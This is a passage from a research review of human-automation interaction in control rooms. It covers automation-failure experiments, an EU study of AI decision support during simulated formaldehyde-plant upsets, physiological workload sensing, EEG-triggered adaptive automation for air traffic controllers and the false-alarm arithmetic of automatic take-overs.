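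The experiment is good evidence that licensed crews can handle a plant fault as well with more automated procedures as with less automated ones, but it does not show how they would handle a fault in the procedure system.

### Making the automation fail

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory did make the automation fail, though on a much simpler plant. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, built a simulation in which hot water flows into two mixing tanks and dilutes an imaginary chemical for two customers. The operator had to keep seven temperatures, levels and concentrations within limits under four arrangements:

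- Manual: the operator set every valve, pump and heater.
- Intermediate: the computer suggested a correction when a value began to drift, and made it if the operator agreed.
- Adaptable: the operator could hand over up to four sections of the plant to the computer, starting with the heater tank.
- Automatic: the computer ran everything unless the operator overrode it.

Sixteen laboratory employees took part for about ten hours each and used all four arrangements. Only four had worked as process operators, but all sixteen first had to run the process by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. In some of the five-minute periods, a customer ordered a different concentration or flow. In others, the automatic control of a pump failed, or the pump began to deliver less without warning. If the pump was under automatic control, the operator had to notice the problem and take over.

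The results followed the lumberjack pattern. Compared with manual control, higher levels of automation kept the process within its limits better in normal operation, but operators' awareness and performance were worse when something failed.

Adaptable automation did not avoid the trade-off, although Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped it would. In normal operation it came closer to the performance of full automation than the intermediate arrangement did, but during faults it was no better than the intermediate arrangement. It did not improve awareness either. An earlier version of the experiment, with 101 psychology students, had also found no difference between the two arrangements. Operators who choose what to hand over know which sections the computer controls, but apparently this does not make them much better at noticing when the computer is doing it badly.

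This experiment answers the main objection to the Halden study, and it compares the same people during routine work and failures. But two faults occurred in every 20-minute session, so the participants must have learned to expect them. An operator whose automation has worked for three years would probably be slower to suspect it, but a licensed operator would also know the plant far better than someone with a few hours of practice. These differences would have opposite effects, and the experiment cannot show which would matter more in a real control room.

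### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the Halden valve led to a wider one about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define it either too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation accidents and incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. They also sorted failures by how they arise, and the table applies their categories to the methanol tank.

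| Kind of failure | How it arises | At the methanol tank |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Part of the automation breaks or its program contains an error | The computer that sets the nitrogen flow loses power |
| Systemic | The automation runs, but on false data, outside the conditions it was designed for, or against another system | The pressure gauge sticks, and the computer holds the wrong pressure |
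| Breakdown of interaction | The design keeps people from understanding what the automation is doing or can do | The computer changes to a mode the operator has never seen |

Skraaning and Jamieson suspected that experimenters nearly always use a sudden, unexplained loss of automation. They report that Kanaan and Donmez checked this against driving experiments. Most of the failures, 82 of them, involved unexpected or hidden modes, so sudden loss was less dominant than Skraaning and Jamieson had thought. But only two experiments used a systemic failure, the kind that occurred at Nanjing when the coordinating software kept running on a false reading.

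The journal published 15 commentaries, several of which disagreed about where the boundary of the automation lies. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed their own classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, and argued that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure of the automation, whatever its cause. By that definition, the procedure system that stopped at the stuck valve did fail. Cooke would go further in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* and place failures within a whole system of people and machines. Chiou (2024) discusses how the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as that system grows, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*.

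Skraaning and Jamieson sympathise with this wider view but oppose including it in the definition of automation failure. They argue that if every bad outcome involving a machine counts as an automation failure, nobody can design an experiment to test the effects of such failures. They are right, because the lumberjack effect could then be neither refuted nor confirmed. Its supporters could call any trouble an automation failure, and its critics could count any plant fault as one.

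Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thinks human-factors specialists should focus on whether the display shows people what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that designers first need to know how automation tends to fail. For example, a designer who has never considered that a gauge can stick is unlikely to build a display that shows when one has.

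Sorting failures by origin groups together failures that affect operators differently. A power cut and a program error are both elementary failures, but a power cut removes the computer's help, while a program error may produce a convincing wrong diagnosis. In the experiment with three aids, the degree of automation affected how people coped with losing the aid, but had no clear effect on whether they followed its wrong advice. Designers of AI support systems should therefore test both situations, because an operator who copes well when the screen goes blank may still miss a false diagnosis.

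### The experiment that is still missing

To settle the question, researchers would have to put licensed crews in a full-scope simulator and compare manual work and at least two degrees of automation. The automation itself would have to fail, stopping in some crews' scenarios and acting on a false reading in others. The researchers would measure how crews do routine work and how they respond to the failure, and ask them during the event what state they believe the plant is in.

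The failure would also have to surprise the crews, so the experiment would need many of them. People who have seen an aid fail once are much harder to mislead, so each crew can provide only one unexpected failure, and different crews have to test different degrees of automation. If 20 per cent of crews missed the failure with less automation and 40 per cent missed it with more, the researchers would need about 80 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they measured response time instead, about 25 crews in each group would give the same chance of detecting a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but that is still far more than the eight crews in the whole Halden experiment.

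The result would be useful to regulators. As NRC (2022) acknowledges, much of the basis for the US nuclear regulator's human-factors guidance comes from research in fields such as aviation and defence and from operating experience. Only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting.

Halden has set up a smaller laboratory that could make it practical to test more operators. According to Skraaning, operators there work one at a time on a simulated small reactor and face systemic automation failures. This leaves out the colleague who might notice the error. The researchers first want to know whether such failures cause trouble at all, and then to test ways of helping operators deal with them. Their stated plan does not include comparing degrees of automation, so they could show that a failure is hard to handle but not that more automation made it harder.

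## Does AI advice help during an upset? The formaldehyde plant experiments

Experiments on failing automation don't show how much an AI adviser helps when its advice is right. The closest test comes from Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC), a research project funded by the European Union. Its researchers simulated the formaldehyde plant from the methanol tank example and had people deal with three upsets, some with an AI support system and some without. With the AI, people started responding much sooner in the two simpler upsets. In the third, an alarm flood, the AI made no clear difference.

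### The plant, the people and the upsets

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour and has 80 alarms, some deliberately irrelevant. The operator has three screens: an overview, a close-up of one section, and a support screen with the alarm list.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the full design. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, along with a few doctoral students and professors. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then handled all three upsets, which lasted 15 to 18 minutes each. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

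- Group 1 had procedures on paper, and all its alarms were white.
- Group 2 had procedures on paper and alarms coloured by priority.
- Group 3 had coloured alarms and procedures on the support screen.
- Group 4 had everything Group 3 had, plus a box with the AI's suggestions.

Comparing Groups 3 and 4 therefore isolates the effect of the AI.

The first upset is the methanol tank's failed nitrogen controller, described earlier. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator must switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. In the third, a temperature controller fails elsewhere in the plant and sets off an alarm flood. Nobody can repair this fault from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone out to the equipment. The operator must also keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute. Everyone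 did the upsets in this order, so they were most practised, but probably also most tired, when they faced the flood.

Several papers report the results, but they seem to describe largely the same people, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares 23 people without the AI and 25 with it. Abbas and colleagues report the same group sizes but give the total as 47 rather than 48. One table in the first paper labels the two groups G3 and G4, so they are probably Groups 3 and 4 of the larger design.

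### How the AI arrives at its advice

The AI's main component is an influence diagram, a network that uses probabilities to link the plant's measurements, possible faults, available actions and possible consequences. The researchers built most of it from physical equations, such as the gas law that relates the tank's pressure to the amount of nitrogen in it.

To find a fault, the system looks for readings that do not belong together. For readings *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, it calculates

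conflict = log [ P(*e*₁) × P(*e*₂) × … / P(*e*₁, *e*₂, …) ].

A positive result means that the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time and the flow is close to zero 5 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5 per cent of the time. But automatic control normally holds the flow near 4 cubic metres an hour, so in the model they might coincide only 0.1 per cent of the time. The ratio of 4.5 to 0.1 is 45, which has a positive logarithm, so the system looks for a fault that would explain the readings, such as a failed controller.

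The diagram then predicts the plant's state over the next ten minutes, one minute at a time, and compares the available actions. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | *e*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *h*, U is the value of each outcome (a cost counts as negative), and P is its probability given the readings *e*. If leaving the valve alone carries a 20 per cent chance of a shutdown that costs 100,000 dollars, its expected utility is −20,000. If opening the valve cuts the chance to 1 per cent, the figure is −1,000, so the system recommends opening it. The operator sees the fault, its likely consequences and only those steps of the procedure that apply.

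The diagram works with ranges, so in the first upset it can only recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement learning agent, trained to keep the process close to its set point, proposes an exact value. In an example from Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the agent proposes 5.6, which the operator sees because it lies inside the range. If the agent had proposed 8, the operator would have seen only the range.

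This is a sensible check on a program whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but it only catches disagreements between the agent and the diagram. If a flow meter gave a false reading, both would use it, and the check could pass a wrong value because the range was also wrong.

The last component, a hidden Markov model, uses the plant's logs to predict whether the operator will fail. Abbas and colleagues added the model after the experiment, so no participant used it.

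The researchers had designed the AI for the faults that participants would face. They considered it infeasible to model the whole plant and built a separate small model for the third upset. The results therefore apply to advice on faults that the AI's builders had foreseen. They don't show how people would cope with advice on an unfamiliar fault, or whether automation bias would lead them to follow wrong advice.

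### A head start of about three minutes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long people took to act after the fault began. The table gives the averages for each group of 21 people.

| Upset and action | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fails: switch the nitrogen valve to manual | 276 s | 107 s |
| Controller fails: finish adjusting the nitrogen | 339 s | 259 s |
| Supply fails: switch the nitrogen valve to manual | 267 s | 63 s |
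| Supply fails: switch to the backup | 361 s | 155 s |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in the second row (p = 0.07).

People with the AI gained all their time before they first touched the controls. In the first upset, they took manual control 169 seconds sooner than people without it but finished only 80 seconds sooner. In the second, they took control and finished about 205 seconds sooner. The AI names the fault before any alarm sounds, while people without it usually had to wait for the alarm, find the right procedure and read it. A simpler early warning with no recommendation might have saved much of the same time, but no group had one.

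*Managing the unexpected*, the 2025 analysis of all four groups, reports that people with the AI also recovered the pressure faster and had fewer alarms in both upsets. In the second upset, they set the pump closer to the value in the procedure and the consequences were milder (p = 0.004), which is the best evidence that the advice made the plant safer. But the share of people who failed did not differ significantly between Groups 3 and 4 in any of the upsets. Almost everyone succeeded in the first upset, so the AI could hardly have reduced failures there.

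Abbas and colleagues found that recovery and consequences were nearly the same with and without the AI, but they averaged each person's results across the three upsets, which would hide a benefit that appeared in only one. They also describe overall performance inconsistently, as better without the AI in the results section but better with it in the discussion. The separate results for each upset are more reliable. In the first two upsets, however, "overall performance" only ranks people by how fast they recovered, so a better score should not count as a benefit beyond faster recovery.

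Abbas and colleagues describe an older experiment that found a similar benefit. Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students an aid for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant upset, and it reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

### Little help in the alarm flood

In the third upset, people with the AI switched the cooling water to manual after 117 seconds on average, compared with 190 seconds for people without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

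Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a "response time" for this upset of 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without. *Managing the unexpected* defines response time in the third upset as survival time, meaning how long a person kept the reactor from overheating, so a longer time is better. If both papers used the same definition, which seems likely, people with the AI lost control of the reactor almost two minutes sooner. This difference also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08 in one paper and 0.06 in the other).

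*Managing the unexpected* uses two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood, and they disagree about the AI.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: paper procedures, white alarms | 22% | 31% |
| 2: paper procedures, coloured alarms | 52% | 38% |
| 3: procedures on screen, coloured alarms | 36% | 43% |
| 4: the same, plus the AI | 31% | 45% |

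The logistic regression appears to treat the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient. This assumes that each additional kind of support shifts the odds by the same amount in every upset. Such a model can't easily show an AI helping in the second upset and hurting in the third, so the steady improvement down its column comes partly from the assumption. The Bayesian network doesn't assume this, so its results deserve more weight. But with 21 people in each group, the difference between 36 and 31 per cent is about one person.

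The evidence is stronger for coloured alarms than for the AI. In the flood, significantly fewer people failed in Group 2 than in Group 1 (p = 0.034), and Group 2 kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). The researchers made about 30 comparisons for each pair of groups, so one or two would probably have been significant by chance, but these two results are consistent with each other. A plant that hasn't yet prioritised its alarms could get this benefit without any AI.

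The researchers' notes suggest why the advice did so little in the flood. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the third upset, the supervisor told people to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but nobody managed it. Across the three upsets, several people did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped important steps in it. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some tried to follow both, thought they contradicted each other, and stopped using the AI. Abbas and colleagues also found that people in the flood struggled to keep to the recommended values. These changed with the state of the reactor, so people had to keep checking the suggestion box while other alarms competed for their attention.

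Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that operators should use such a system when they have too little time for the ordinary procedures. Their results support this for a single fault with a clear remedy, like the loss of the nitrogen supply, but not for an alarm flood, when operators have the least time.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. This would avoid some of the confusion between two sets of instructions, but operators would lose much of the head start that was the AI's main benefit.

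### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in overall NASA-TLX workload score (p = 0.59), so their tests support a narrower claim than the lower workload that Abbas and colleagues report. Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only frustration was significantly lower with the AI. If the AI had no effect and the scales were independent, at least one of the six would still show a significant difference about a quarter of the time.

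Heart rate was slightly lower with the AI (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another), but the researchers had usable data from only 31 people and did not adjust for individual differences. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and Amazu, 2025) later used analysis of covariance, which can make such adjustments.

Abbas and colleagues contradict themselves on situation awareness. They report in their abstract and conclusion that the AI increased it, but in their results and discussion that it was lower. In the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) still report an increase in the abstract, but warn in the introduction that awareness may fall.

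Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured awareness in two ways. The groups did not differ significantly on the SART questionnaire, in which people rate their own awareness. The researchers also asked people three questions during each upset and scored the answers from 1 to 5. People with the AI scored significantly lower on these questions.

The comparison was not quite fair. For the first question, people without the AI had to say which alarm they should check first, while people with it had to say what its suggestion was about. The second question also differed between the groups. The AI group got the first question as early as the second minute, while many of the others got it around the sixth, after more time to study the plant. Because the questions differed, whoever scored the answers must have known which group each person was in.

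The third question avoids the wording problem because everyone was asked what they expected to change in the plant after what they had just done, and why. People with the AI also scored significantly lower on this question, though the difference on the second was not significant. So the drop in awareness is probably real, at least for students with an hour's training. A person can restore the pressure by following a short list of steps without working out why it fell.

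Within the AI group, people who followed the recommended values more closely answered the questions better. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that following the AI improves awareness. It could equally be that people who understood the plant found the advice easier to follow.

### Predicting who will fail

An adaptive system needs to detect when an operator is about to fail. One way to do this is with a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between a few states that can't be observed directly, and each state makes certain behaviour more likely. Suppose an operator who is coping opens many screens in 10 per cent of minutes, and one who is lost does so in 60 per cent. If the model starts with a 20 per cent chance that the operator is lost, one minute of opening many screens raises it to 60 per cent, since (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6. A second such minute raises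 it to 90 per cent, if the operator's state has not changed.

Abbas and colleagues used a three-state model that draws on plant measurements, alarms and the operator's actions. They took one state to represent failure and report that the model predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8 per cent accuracy, often well in advance.

That figure may not hold for new operators. The preprint describes no test on people whose logs the researchers had not used to build the model, and a model built from so few people can learn their peculiarities and do much worse on the next operator. About two thirds of Groups 3 and 4 also failed in the flood, by the Bayesian network's estimates, so predicting failure for everyone would have been right about two thirds of the time. Abbas and colleagues do not report how often the model predicted failure for people who went on to succeed, which a designer would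 have to know before using the model as a trigger. They leave evaluating the prediction to a future experiment.

*Managing the unexpected* studies the same problem with data from 87 of the 92 people. Its Bayesian network correctly predicted success or failure in 89.5 per cent of cases. Always predicting success would have been right in 72 per cent. Predicting failure in the flood and success in the other two upsets would have been right in about 82 per cent, by the network's own estimates. Information about what the operators did therefore improved accuracy by perhaps seven percentage points.

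This time the researchers tested the model on held-out cases. But they split the cases at random, and each person had contributed three. They do not mention keeping each person's cases together, so the model may often have been tested on people whose other cases were in its training data.

The number of alarms was the best predictor of failure, followed by the type of upset. The numbers of screens opened and alarms acknowledged were weaker predictors. However, the researchers counted alarms over the whole upset, including any that sounded after the operator had already lost control. For the flood, they used survival time as the response time, which is nearly the same as the outcome. The model may therefore be better at recognising a failure afterwards than at predicting one in time to help. To build a trigger, the researchers would have to show that the first few minutes of data are enough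 to predict failure.

Reaction time did not help to predict failure in either model, but it was where the AI had its clearest effect. That people act sooner with an AI is therefore weak evidence that fewer of them will fail. Speed could still matter in other upsets, since in the first upset even people who reacted slowly had time to recover.

### Take-over as a proposal

Abbas and colleagues propose using this prediction to trigger the take-over. The computer would act only after the operator confirmed, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. The system could also choose which tasks to automate.

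The researchers proposed this take-over but did not test it. In these experiments, the AI only gave advice, and people worked all the controls. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the published dataset. Other researchers could use it to test how well the model predicts failure in people whose data were not used to train it, but they could not use it to test a take-over, because none took place.

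Abbas and colleagues suggest that a take-over would help during an alarm flood, because the agent can adjust the controls faster than a person. That is plausible. The agent already calculates a cooling temperature for the reactor, and if it could also set that temperature, the operator would be free to call the supervisor and deal with the other alarms. An experiment could compare this arrangement with advice alone, using the same upset and simulator.

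Having to confirm each suggestion might still hinder operators. People in the AI group were supposed to press a button to acknowledge each one, but Amazu and colleagues report that they frequently overlooked it, even though the button blinked whenever the advice changed.

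## Can a machine tell that an operator is overloaded?

An adaptive system has to detect trouble early enough to help. The model that predicted failure at the formaldehyde plant with 95.8 per cent accuracy used plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions, so it would have little information about an operator who was silently studying a display.

Some researchers look for overload in signals from the operator's brain, heart, skin and eyes. These signals change with mental effort in the laboratory, and in two experiments air traffic controllers' brain signals triggered changes in the automation while they worked. Neither experiment tested whether the signals could identify controllers who were about to fail, which the people running a plant would need to know.

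### What the sensors measure

Most of the table below follows the summary of earlier research in *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments* (Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues, 2025).

| Signal | What the sensor records | What researchers look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain rhythms (EEG) | Voltages at electrodes on the scalp | Under load, stronger theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) at the front of the head and weaker alpha waves (about 8–12) | Fatigue also strengthens theta waves |
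| Brain oxygen (fNIRS) | Infrared light shone through the forehead, which is absorbed differently by blood with and without oxygen | More oxygen-rich blood as mental effort rises | The level can fall again when a task becomes too hard |
| Heartbeat (ECG) | The timing of each beat | Under stress, a faster pulse with less variation between beats | Speech, posture and fitness also affect it |
| Skin conductance (GSR) | Sweat on the fingers | A higher level during stress | Almost any unexpected event causes a brief jump |
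| Eye movements | Where a person looks, and for how long | Slow reactions to new objects on the screen | Frequent glances can mean careful watching or aimless looking |
| Control actions | The speed and accuracy of responses | Slower responses, especially in side tasks | There is nothing to record while the person only watches |

Overload, stress and engagement are different states with overlapping signs, and a fast pulse can accompany any of them. Overloaded operators have more to do than they can manage. Stress is the body's reaction to a demand or threat, and a single frightening alarm can cause it. Engaged operators are concentrating hard and may be coping well.

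### Harder work without more measurable stress

Dybvik and colleagues recorded brain rhythms, brain oxygen, heartbeat and skin conductance together while 30 people played the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into rows. Each person played for four minutes at an easy speed, four at a hard speed and four at a speed that kept rising. They also had to switch off an alarm that sounded five times in each session. A lost game restarted automatically, and people played an average of 6.5 games at the hard speed compared with 1.7 at the easy one, which shows that the hard speed was harder for them.

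The brain measurements changed with the difficulty, but not in a simple way. In the first minute of play, theta waves at the back of the head were stronger at the hard speed. Oxygen-rich blood was lower at seven measuring points, which suggests less mental activity, but oxygen-poor blood was also lower at four, which suggests more. When the speed kept rising, brain activity was generally highest at the start and fell as the game got harder. Dybvik and colleagues think people may have tired or given up.

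A measure that rises with workload but falls when the operator is overwhelmed is awkward to use as a trigger for automation. Suppose an operator's brain-oxygen reading is 40 in quiet work, 70 in demanding but manageable work, and 40 again when the operator is overwhelmed. A system that takes over when the reading rises above 60 and hands back when it falls below 50 would return the task just as the operator stopped coping.

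People rated their stress at 4.4 out of 7 at the hard speed and 3.2 at the easy speed. Yet no measure of skin conductance differed between the sessions, and no heart measure differed between hard and easy play. In the session with rising speed, two of 17 heart measures changed between the first and second halves, but about one would be expected to change by chance.

The experiment does not show that stress is undetectable. Dybvik and colleagues suspect that the alarms and the prize, a gift certificate for the best player, kept everyone tense throughout. But alarms also sound during a plant upset, and a lot is at stake, so an operator who is coping may be as tense as one who is not.

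### The nuclear regulator's experiments

The NRC has compared several of these measurements on a simulated reactor. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) describes two experiments, with 45 and 31 students who had never operated a plant. The students worked through a simplified emergency procedure for a complete loss of alternating current. Each student was part of a crew of three, and researchers played the other two members from a script.

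The procedure included checking a control's state, operating a control, and watching a gauge for five minutes to detect a change. The second experiment added small adjustments to the power level. Its gauge-watching results show how much the choice of measurement matters.

| Measurement | Gauge watching compared with the other main tasks | What that would usually suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lowest, at 83% | The task was hard |
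| Brain oxygen | Fell least from its resting level | The task took more effort |
| Beta waves (14–30 cycles a second) | Rose least | The task took less effort |
| Heart rate and its variability | No significant difference | Nothing |
| Students' own ratings during the tasks | No significant difference | Nothing |

Watkins and colleagues think that watching a gauge demands sustained attention while making people less alert. That would explain why brain oxygen and beta wave readings seem to conflict, and it supports their warning against relying on one sensor. It also means a designer can't simply average the readings into one workload score, because an operator straining to stay awake might get a normal score.

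The first experiment compared level 5 of the ten-level scale, where students had to approve each of the computer's decisions, with level 6, where the computer went ahead unless they overrode it within a set time. Students reacted faster at level 6, in 7.3 seconds instead of 8.8, but they felt more time pressure (28 out of 100 instead of 19). Their theta waves and heartbeats also suggested more work, perhaps because they had to keep track of the time left to object. An adaptive system that responded to a rising workload by moving from level 5 to level 6 could therefore increase the workload further.

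None of these students was overloaded, however, so the experiments compare sensors on fairly easy tasks. In the second experiment, students rated their workload at about 17 out of 100. One version highlighted a group of controls instead of the exact one to make the task harder, but the overall rating hardly changed. Students still missed about four in ten of the warnings on a separate set of gauges they were supposed to monitor throughout, so a low workload does not guarantee that an operator is paying attention.

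### Two experiments with air traffic controllers

The sensors in the experiments described so far only recorded data, but in two others they also controlled the automation. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, gave air traffic controllers more help when their brain signals indicated overload. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, gave controllers more work when the signals indicated that they were losing vigilance, the ability to stay alert while little happens.

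| | Aricò and colleagues: overload | Di Flumeri and colleagues: loss of vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 trainees finishing a three-year course | 14 professionals |
| Calibration for each person | 3 minutes of easy traffic and 3 of hard | 15 minutes of watching automated traffic |
| Test | 15 minutes with the trigger, 15 without | 45 minutes with the trigger, 45 without |
| What the trigger switched | Display aids | The level of automation |
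| Performance | Faster responses (p = 0.045) | Not measured |
| Workload questionnaire | No significant difference (p = 0.068) | No significant difference |

Both systems used a classifier, a program that sorts brain signals into two classes, here "high" and "low". It calculates

*y* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *f* is the strength of a brain rhythm at one electrode. The program chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* during calibration, so that *y* differs as much as possible between the two conditions.

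Suppose that for one controller *y* is 0.1 times the theta strength, minus 0.05 times the alpha strength, plus 0.1. In calm traffic, with theta at 4 and alpha at 6, *y* is 0.2. In heavy traffic, with theta at 7 and alpha at 4, it is 0.6. Aricò and colleagues smoothed *y* over 30 seconds and set a separate threshold for each person, which averaged 0.48. If this controller's *y* jumped from 0.2 to 0.6, the smoothed value would cross 0.48 after 21 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for a methanol tank two minutes from danger, but less acceptable for one with 40 seconds left.

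On the calibration data, the classifier distinguished easy traffic from hard with an average accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the classifier detected a high workload, the screen hid aircraft that did not concern the controller, showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision warnings more conspicuous. The computer never took over decisions or instructions to pilots.

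The aids came on more often in the hard part of the test than in the easy part (p = 0.04). The brain index rose in heavier traffic when trainees worked without the aids, but did not rise significantly when they had them. Trainees also completed on-screen actions faster with the aids, though the researchers did not report whether they handled the traffic more safely. The experiment did not test aids that stayed on all the time or came on when the number of aircraft passed a limit. It is therefore stronger evidence for the aids than for using brain signals to switch them on.

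In the experiment on vigilance, the automation normally solved nearly all problems by itself. Every five minutes, the system checked the controller's brain signals and reduced the automation if vigilance had mostly been low. The controller then had to accept aircraft by hand and resolve conflicts, while the screen highlighted any aircraft the controller had not looked at for some time.

With the trigger on, the share of time that the classifier rated as low vigilance fell from 60 to 39 per cent (p = 0.002). Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner, although the highlighting may have helped. Di Flumeri and colleagues report in the abstract that performance measures confirmed the benefit, but later explain that they could not measure performance because controllers had nothing to do while the automation was in full control.

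Their eye-tracking results are also hard to interpret. They had planned to treat more glances per second as a sign of vigilance, but controllers made slightly fewer when the trigger was on (4.3 instead of 4.6). They then suggested that fewer, longer looks meant more careful attention. That may be true, but a measure can't serve as a trigger if both a rise and a fall can be read as better attention.

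The researchers acknowledge that they should also have tested automation that changed at random times. They expect random changes to work less well, but in the flight experiment described earlier, returning a task on a fixed schedule was enough to make people better at monitoring.

The two systems would also be hard to combine. Stronger theta waves can indicate either heavy load or fatigue. An overloaded operator needs the computer to take work away, while a drowsy one may need some work back. An operator handling an alarm flood at four in the morning could be both overloaded and drowsy.

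### Who can take a task back

Overload may also be the wrong measure for deciding whether to hand a task back to the operator. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022) had people direct simulated air traffic with an aid that sometimes missed upcoming conflicts between aircraft, which the person then had to notice and act on. During the task, people rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the aid.

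Workload did not predict how well people intervened, but trust did, at least among those whose average trust was at or above the group's. When their trust rose above their own usual level, they responded more slowly to the next failure. Among people who were generally less tired than the group, an increase in fatigue went with better responses.

The control loop described earlier returned control of the methanol tank to the operator when their workload had fallen far enough. The findings of Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a low workload is not sufficient, because an operator with plenty of time may have stopped checking what the computer does. However, the trust ratings came from questions, which nobody can ask an operator every few minutes during an upset. A system would need a substitute measure, such as how often the operator opens the tank's display while the computer is in control.

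### How many take-overs would be unnecessary

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has 1,000 upsets and that the operator would fail in 50 of them without help. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent would flag 45 of those 50. If its specificity is 95 per cent, it would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 950 upsets that the operator could handle, which is about 48, so roughly half of its alarms would be false.

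The detector flags 45 of the 50 failures and misses five. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 950 operators, or about 48. The computer therefore takes over 93 times, and roughly half of those take-overs are unnecessary. The proportion depends heavily on how often operators fail:

| Failures without help, per 1,000 upsets | Needed take-overs | Unneeded take-overs | Share unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
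| 10 | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

The same detector looks worse with a better-trained crew, because fewer operators need help. If researchers tested a detector on students who often failed, a much larger share of its alarms would be false when it monitored licensed operators.

Real detectors may also be less accurate than this one. Aricò and colleagues separated easy traffic from hard with 75 per cent accuracy. If both figures were 75 per cent, the computer would take control 275 times in the middle case to prevent 38 failures, and about six in seven of those take-overs would be unnecessary. Failure is also harder to predict than workload, because many people who are working very hard still succeed.

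A specificity of 95 per cent must also apply to the whole upset. A system that checks the operator every 30 seconds for 15 minutes makes 30 decisions. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding overload, and the errors were independent, 79 per cent of the operators who were coping would lose a task to the machine at least once. To keep that figure at 5 per cent, the system could be wrong in only about one check in 600.

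Whether it is acceptable for half the take-overs to be unneeded depends on how much harm they do. Suppose the computer mishandles one upset in 20 and the operator cannot correct it in time. If operators would have failed in 50 of every 1,000 upsets, the computer would correctly handle about 43 of those and mishandle two or three that the operator would have handled. Most plant managers would accept that. If operators would have failed in only ten, the computer would correctly handle eight or nine of those and still mishandle two or three that the operator would have handled. If they would have failed in only two or three, the system would do about as much harm as good.

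### From the laboratory to the control room

Brain signals differ from person to person, so both air traffic experiments calibrated the classifier for each participant shortly before the test. A control room operator would also need a calibration, perhaps at the start of every shift, unless one stayed valid for weeks. Aricò and colleagues designed their classifier to use few signals, partly to keep it from fitting the calibration data too closely, which makes a classifier less reliable over time.

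It is also unclear what to calibrate a classifier against. Three minutes of heavy air traffic are easy to simulate for this purpose, but a plant cannot stage a dangerous upset every morning. Di Flumeri and colleagues assumed that controllers were alert in the first five minutes of a quiet session and less alert in the last five, so their classifier may partly have learned to recognise other changes over a quarter of an hour, such as changes in posture.

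The equipment can fail too. The NRC researchers had usable heart-rate data from both versions of the second experiment for only 19 of the 31 students, partly because of sensor problems. Dybvik and colleagues had to discard the EEG recordings of five of their 30 participants, even though everyone was sitting at a desk. Operators in an upset talk, turn and walk between panels, which may disturb the recordings more. It would be dangerous for a system to treat a missing signal as a sign that the operator is calm, but if it assumed overload instead, it would take over whenever an electrode came loose.

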